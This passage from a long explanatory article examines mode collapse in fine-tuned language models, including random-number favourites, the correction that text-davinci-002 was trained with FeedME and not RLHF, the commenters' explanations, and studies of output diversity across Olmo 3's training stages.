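Here p(n) is the probability of the number n, and N is how many numbers there are. Suppose a model gives four numbers probabilities of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent. An even share is 25 per cent, so the differences are 45, 15, 15 and 15 points. They add up to 90, and half of that is 45, so the distance is 0.45. This means that 45 per cent of the probability would have to move to make the spread even. A perfectly even spread has a distance of 0. Putting all the probability on one number gives a distance of 1 − 1/N, which is 0.75 for four numbers and about 0.967 for thirty.

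Fifteen pairs of base and tuned models gave usable answers. For a random integer from 1 to 30, all fifteen were less even after tuning, by amounts that varied enormously. These five pairs show the range:

| Model | Distance before tuning | Distance after tuning | Favourite before | Favourite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
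| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

After tuning, gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of 1.000, to three decimal places. Before tuning, it had given 17 slightly less than an even share of the probability.

The models are all small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and Ansari relied on one main prompt. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples and the tuned models a chat request with the start of the answer filled in, so the format may explain some of the difference, but it can hardly explain a change as large as gemma's.

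### Where the favourites come from

These measurements support two of janus's observations. The first is that the base model's preferences don't predict the tuned model's favourite. Only three of Ansari's fifteen pairs kept the same favourite for the range from 1 to 30. The top answer from Qwen3-1.7B's base model was 17, at 18 per cent, but tuning cut that to 0.04 per cent and raised 15 to 99.3 per cent. Base models are better predictors on small ranges. The most common answer from West and Potts' base models was already 7, which was also the favourite of most of Ansari's base models for the range from 1 to 10.

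The concentration comes from the model, not from the sampling settings. Ansari checked a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to 95 per cent of the probability, and found that it typically added only 0.035 to the distance from an even spread.

Some of the numbers are familiar too. For integers from 1 to 100, the tuned models' most common favourite was 42. They almost never chose the first or last number in the range, and they avoided multiples of 10, which the base models did not. The numbers 97 and 33 fit this pattern, but text-davinci-002's preference for the highest roll of a die doesn't. However, Ansari asked for random integers and did not test dice.

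Human habits may explain which numbers become favourites, but not how strongly the models prefer them. About 28 per cent of people asked for a number from 0 to 9 chose 7. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 10, it chose 7 in 97 per cent of its answers. A model that accurately imitated people would be far less predictable.

Some evidence also suggests that the favourites were already in the base models. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked two families of models for random integers, die rolls and similar choices, using 100 different openings for each request, from the formal to a mock drum roll. The base models' preferences changed a great deal with the opening, whereas small changes of wording had barely affected davinci's. After supervised fine-tuning, the preferences were nearly the same for every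 opening, and they closely matched those the base model had shown with one of the openings.

On this account, tuning selects one of the base model's many sets of preferences and applies it everywhere. A comparison that uses a single prompt, such as janus's or Ansari's, could easily miss that set. However, a fairly close match is not very surprising when there are 100 openings to search. Samanta and colleagues also couldn't find a fairly close match for more open-ended requests, such as a random colour name.

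Ansari's pairs compare each base model only with the finished model, so they cannot show which stage of training is responsible. The version of Llama-3.1 with supervised fine-tuning alone already favoured 7, so that preference, at least, did not need reinforcement learning.

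## How text-davinci-002 was really trained, and what that changed

text-davinci-002 had not gone through reinforcement learning either. janus found this out about two weeks after publishing the post at most, when several people whom janus considered credible said that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model. janus then went looking for the real method and found a side note in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a blog post from January of that year. According to the note, the models that OpenAI sold had learned from the same human feedback data as those in its research, but through a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI promised to describe the method in a later publication.

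janus retitled the post, added the notice at the top and published a separate announcement, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, so that people who had already read the original would see the correction. At that point janus could only call the training a "mystery method".

OpenAI published the method's name soon afterwards in its "Model index for researchers", a web page describing how it had trained most of its models. The index listed text-davinci-002 under FeedME, short for "feedback made easy", along with text-davinci-001 and two smaller models. It listed text-davinci-003 under RLHF.

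The index was much more likely published in late November 2022 than in October, the date one LessWrong user later gave. An October date would mean that janus and the post's readers had overlooked a public answer. Conjecture's retrospective of 23 November already links to janus's announcement, which says that, as far as janus knew, OpenAI had published only the side note on the question. A commenter later wrote under the announcement that OpenAI had "just released" a description of its models. That description covered text-davinci-003, which came out on 28 November according to *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* by Scale, which supplied the human feedback for that model. The index now survives only in a web archive and in papers and forum comments that quote it.

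### Why so many readers assumed RLHF

Much of the confusion came from the name InstructGPT. OpenAI's research paper used it for models that had gone through all three steps of RLHF, and the company then gave the same name to the models it sold. In the January post, OpenAI announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API and called RLHF its "core technique" for training them, mentioning another method only in the side note.

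OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published in August, calls RLHF "our main technique for aligning our deployed language models today" and gives InstructGPT as the example. dkirmani (2022) copied it to LessWrong in *OpenAI's Alignment Plans*. That copy has no side note about a different method, but it mentions that some customers found InstructGPT "significantly less creative" than the base models, which OpenAI hadn't realised from running public benchmarks. So OpenAI had heard complaints about something like mode collapse more than two months before janus's post.

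janus could not remember how the assumption had turned into a certainty. For months janus had talked to dozens of people about odd behaviour "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting, and may have taken the silence of people who seemed likely to know as confirmation. The behaviour itself added to janus's confidence, because RLHF would have explained it so well. That was partly circular, since the observations that needed explaining also served as evidence for the explanation.

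In February 2025 another LessWrong post accused OpenAI of lying about its research. One commenter disagreed, arguing that OpenAI had never explicitly said text-davinci-002 was the model from the paper, and that individual researchers had cleared up the confusion, although the organisation had not done much to help. The accuser then asked for a single example of someone who had read the documentation correctly between the January announcement and the index, and maintained that OpenAI had lied, or at least been extremely misleading, for ten months.

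The January post is hard to call a lie, because its side note disclosed the difference. The August statement is harder to defend, because it is true only if "RLHF" includes any training on human ratings. Some researchers use the term that way. One argued on LessWrong that repeatedly training a model to imitate its own top-rated outputs is a form of reinforcement learning, though others found that usage confusing. But OpenAI's own index listed the two methods separately. "Misleading" seems a fair description, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead.

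### How FeedME works

The index gives only a short description, but the main steps are clear:

1. Existing models write answers to prompts.
2. Human raters give each answer a score for overall quality.
3. OpenAI keeps the answers that score 7 out of 7 and discards the rest.
4. It adds answers written by people.
5. It trains the new model to predict all these answers, one token at a time.

In RLHF, the model keeps writing new answers during training, and a low score can push it away from an answer. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* pointed out that an unwanted habit can reinforce itself because the model learns from its own new answers. FeedME's final step uses a fixed set of answers that leaves out the rejected ones, so they have no direct effect on the model. OpenAI has not said how many answers it used or how many times it trained the model on them.

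The correction undermines one of janus's reasons for suspecting reinforcement learning. Ordinary next-token training penalises overconfidence, so janus took text-davinci-002's near-certainty as a sign of some other objective. But supervised fine-tuning normally uses the same penalty as base-model training. The certainty more likely came from fine-tuning examples that were too uniform, from too many passes through them, or from the way the model extended their style to unfamiliar prompts.

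Selection can make examples less varied even when the discarded answers are good. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, and raters give full marks to the first twice as often as to the second. The first answer then makes up 2/3 of the accepted examples, and a new model that imitates them exactly will give it 2/3 of the time. Repeating the selection on the new model's answers raises the share to 4/5, and a third round raises it to 8/9, by which point the entropy has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.5.

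In general, each round multiplies an answer's probability by its acceptance rate, a(y), and rescales:

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × a(y)

The best possible RLHF model follows the same pattern, with exp(r/β) in place of a(y). In the earlier example of RLHF, a one-point difference in score made one answer 148 times as likely as another. A supervised method that doubled the odds each round would take a little over seven rounds to do the same, so it can in principle achieve the same result in smaller steps. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such rounds went into text-davinci-002.

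Selection by raters explains the model's evasive answer to "Are bugs real?" better than it explains its tendency to answer 97 when asked for a random number. Raters may well have preferred cautious replies to questions that looked controversial, but they had no obvious reason to prefer 97 to another number.

### Did FeedME copy an older collapse?

Another possibility is that the examples already showed mode collapse before the raters saw them. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* had asked Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, which models generated the rated answers, and quoted his reply as "A mix of previously trained models", with "very few samples from base models if any". The index similarly describes FeedME models as learning from the best completions of all OpenAI's models.

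If some of those earlier models had gone through RLHF and gave the same stock answers, FeedME may only have copied those answers. The commenter thought it would then make sense to attribute them to RLHF after all. But Leike didn't say in the reply how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. As the commenter acknowledged, they could have been RLHF models, models trained only on human-written answers, earlier FeedME models or something else.

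text-davinci-003 is the main evidence against this hypothesis. It did go through RLHF, and its random numbers were much closer to davinci's than to text-davinci-002's. If RLHF reliably produced a favourite number, text-davinci-003 should have had one too. The objection isn't decisive, because text-davinci-003 came later and can't reveal what the earlier models were like.

Scale found that text-davinci-002 largely failed to rhyme when asked for a rhyming poem, while text-davinci-003 succeeded. So the stereotyped rhyming quatrains that gwern noticed in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had also trained with reinforcement learning, probably didn't come from text-davinci-002. RLHF seems to have coincided with less collapse on numbers in text-davinci-003 but more collapse on poems in ChatGPT. This fits poorly with the idea that one general collapse passed from model to model.

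### What happened to the post's claims

janus's observations stand, because none of them depends on how OpenAI trained the model. The attribution to RLHF falls. janus could still cite the summariser and the wedding-party model, and concluded that RLHF and some other method can both cause mode collapse. But OpenAI had overtrained both of those models, so they are poor evidence about RLHF at normal strength.

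The correction weakens the argument from attractors. Next-token training scores each token separately, and janus suspected that a model whose text keeps returning to the same ending had learned from judgements of the whole outcome, as in reinforcement learning. FeedME's final step doesn't reward the model for reaching a particular ending, but raters did judge whole answers, and their judgements decided which examples the model saw. In a footnote, janus took the shared feedback data as apparent confirmation of the original suspicion. That is possible, but imitation is a simpler explanation. If most of the accepted answers to controversial questions end by leaving the matter to the individual, a model that imitates them will tend to end that way too, even after someone edits the middle of its answer. Imitation is also a simpler explanation for janus's impression that the model behaved like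 an agent with a goal.

Ben Pace had chosen the post for LessWrong's curated list of recommended posts because it showed so clearly how RLHF changes a language model. After the correction, he added that he probably wouldn't have curated it if he had known, though he still found it interesting.

The correction makes the result more surprising. People already had good reason to expect reinforcement learning to reduce variety. It was less obvious that imitating good answers could do so, and could affect kinds of text that the examples probably didn't cover. A commenter on the announcement similarly said the findings were still very interesting because they implied that further fine-tuning changes a model's distribution significantly.

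### The commenters' explanations

Several commenters had attributed the collapse to how people rate answers. Their explanations apply to text-davinci-002 only if they work without a reward model.

Christiano's explanation, that a reward model scores one answer at a time, still partly applies. FeedME's raters also scored each answer separately, so they couldn't penalise repetition across answers either. But reinforcement learning can turn a tiny difference in score into a strong preference, whereas imitation, which FeedME used, largely preserves the mix of answers in its training data. If raters had accepted every number equally often, and the models that wrote the answers had chosen numbers evenly, FeedME would have had an even spread to imitate. Scoring answers separately therefore explains why nothing corrected the model's preference for certain numbers, but not how that preference arose.

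Another commenter, xuan, described a base model as a mixture of speakers with different goals. When people rate answers on a single scale of "goodness", training favours the few goals that score well, and the others disappear. xuan suggested asking raters different questions, such as whether an answer was interesting, helpful or accurate, and training the model to imitate the resulting range of answers instead of using PPO.

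This explanation fits FeedME well, since raters gave one score for overall quality and only the top score counted. But text-davinci-002 learned by imitation and still collapsed, so replacing PPO isn't enough as a remedy. This case doesn't test the other half of the proposal, which is to ask raters a variety of questions.

gwern agreed with xuan and went further. In gwern's account, RLHF removes the uncertainty about who is speaking because it leaves only one possible speaker, the character that the reward model defines by averaging all the raters. FeedME has no reward model, but a collection of answers filtered for the same kind of quality could define a single character too.

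gwern's proposed remedy would also work with supervised training. Each example would carry the number of the person who rated it. If 100 raters had each supplied a random number, the model might memorise all 100 choices. A user could then ask for the choice of rater 101, who doesn't exist. With nothing to recall, the model would have to draw from the spread it had seen across the other raters, and the user could ask for rater 102 to get another number.

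One commenter doubted that xuan's idea covered every case and asked what conversational goal could make 97 the best random number. This is a good objection because, although a single character might well have a favourite number, the theory doesn't explain why the preference was so strong.

### The same question in open models

A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* thought that experiments on OpenAI's models could not settle these questions, because outsiders didn't know what data the models were trained on. In the commenter's view, settling them would require training several models by different methods on known data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did something close to this with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training.

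They compared three lines of models, all built from the same base model with 7 billion parameters. The Think line learned to write out its reasoning before answering, from about 2.3 million examples generated by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line learned to answer directly, from a broader set of sources. The developers then trained both lines with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally with reinforcement learning. For the third line, RL-Zero, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

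Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used a separate model to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
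| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think's first stage resembles FeedME because both trained a model to imitate answers written by other models. Think's first stage removed more than 60% of the diversity before any training on preferences. Telling the finished model to skip its reasoning didn't restore that diversity, so the reasoning format wasn't the cause. Unlike Think's first stage, FeedME also used human-written answers and a filter based on ratings, and OpenAI may have used answers from more than two models.

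The Instruct figures don't cleanly show that broader data does less damage, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62 per cent of its diversity. Instruct's loss of 38 per cent is therefore a partial recovery, and some of that recovery may come from retraining a collapsed model rather than from the wider choice of sources. By the end of training, Instruct had slightly less diversity than Think.

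Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much on tasks where a program can verify the answer. When they counted only correct answers, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following precise instructions. Think's stories scored far higher than the base model's for varied wording but far lower for varied content, which supports gwern's warning that varied wording can hide sameness in the whole.

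RL-Zero's 93 per cent doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause. Its rewards were mostly checkable, such as whether a mathematical answer was right or a program passed its tests, and did not come from human preferences. A checkable reward can accept many different solutions equally, while a reward model trained on preferences ranks them. RL-Zero also changed the base model much less in other ways. It solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think, and its stories were no better than the base model's.

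Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards could still sharply narrow a model's outputs. In the Instruct line, that stage removed 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on the same mathematics problems, apparently by favouring the most common correct method. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected reward narrows outputs by itself, because answers that are already common get larger updates and so become even more likely than equally good ones.
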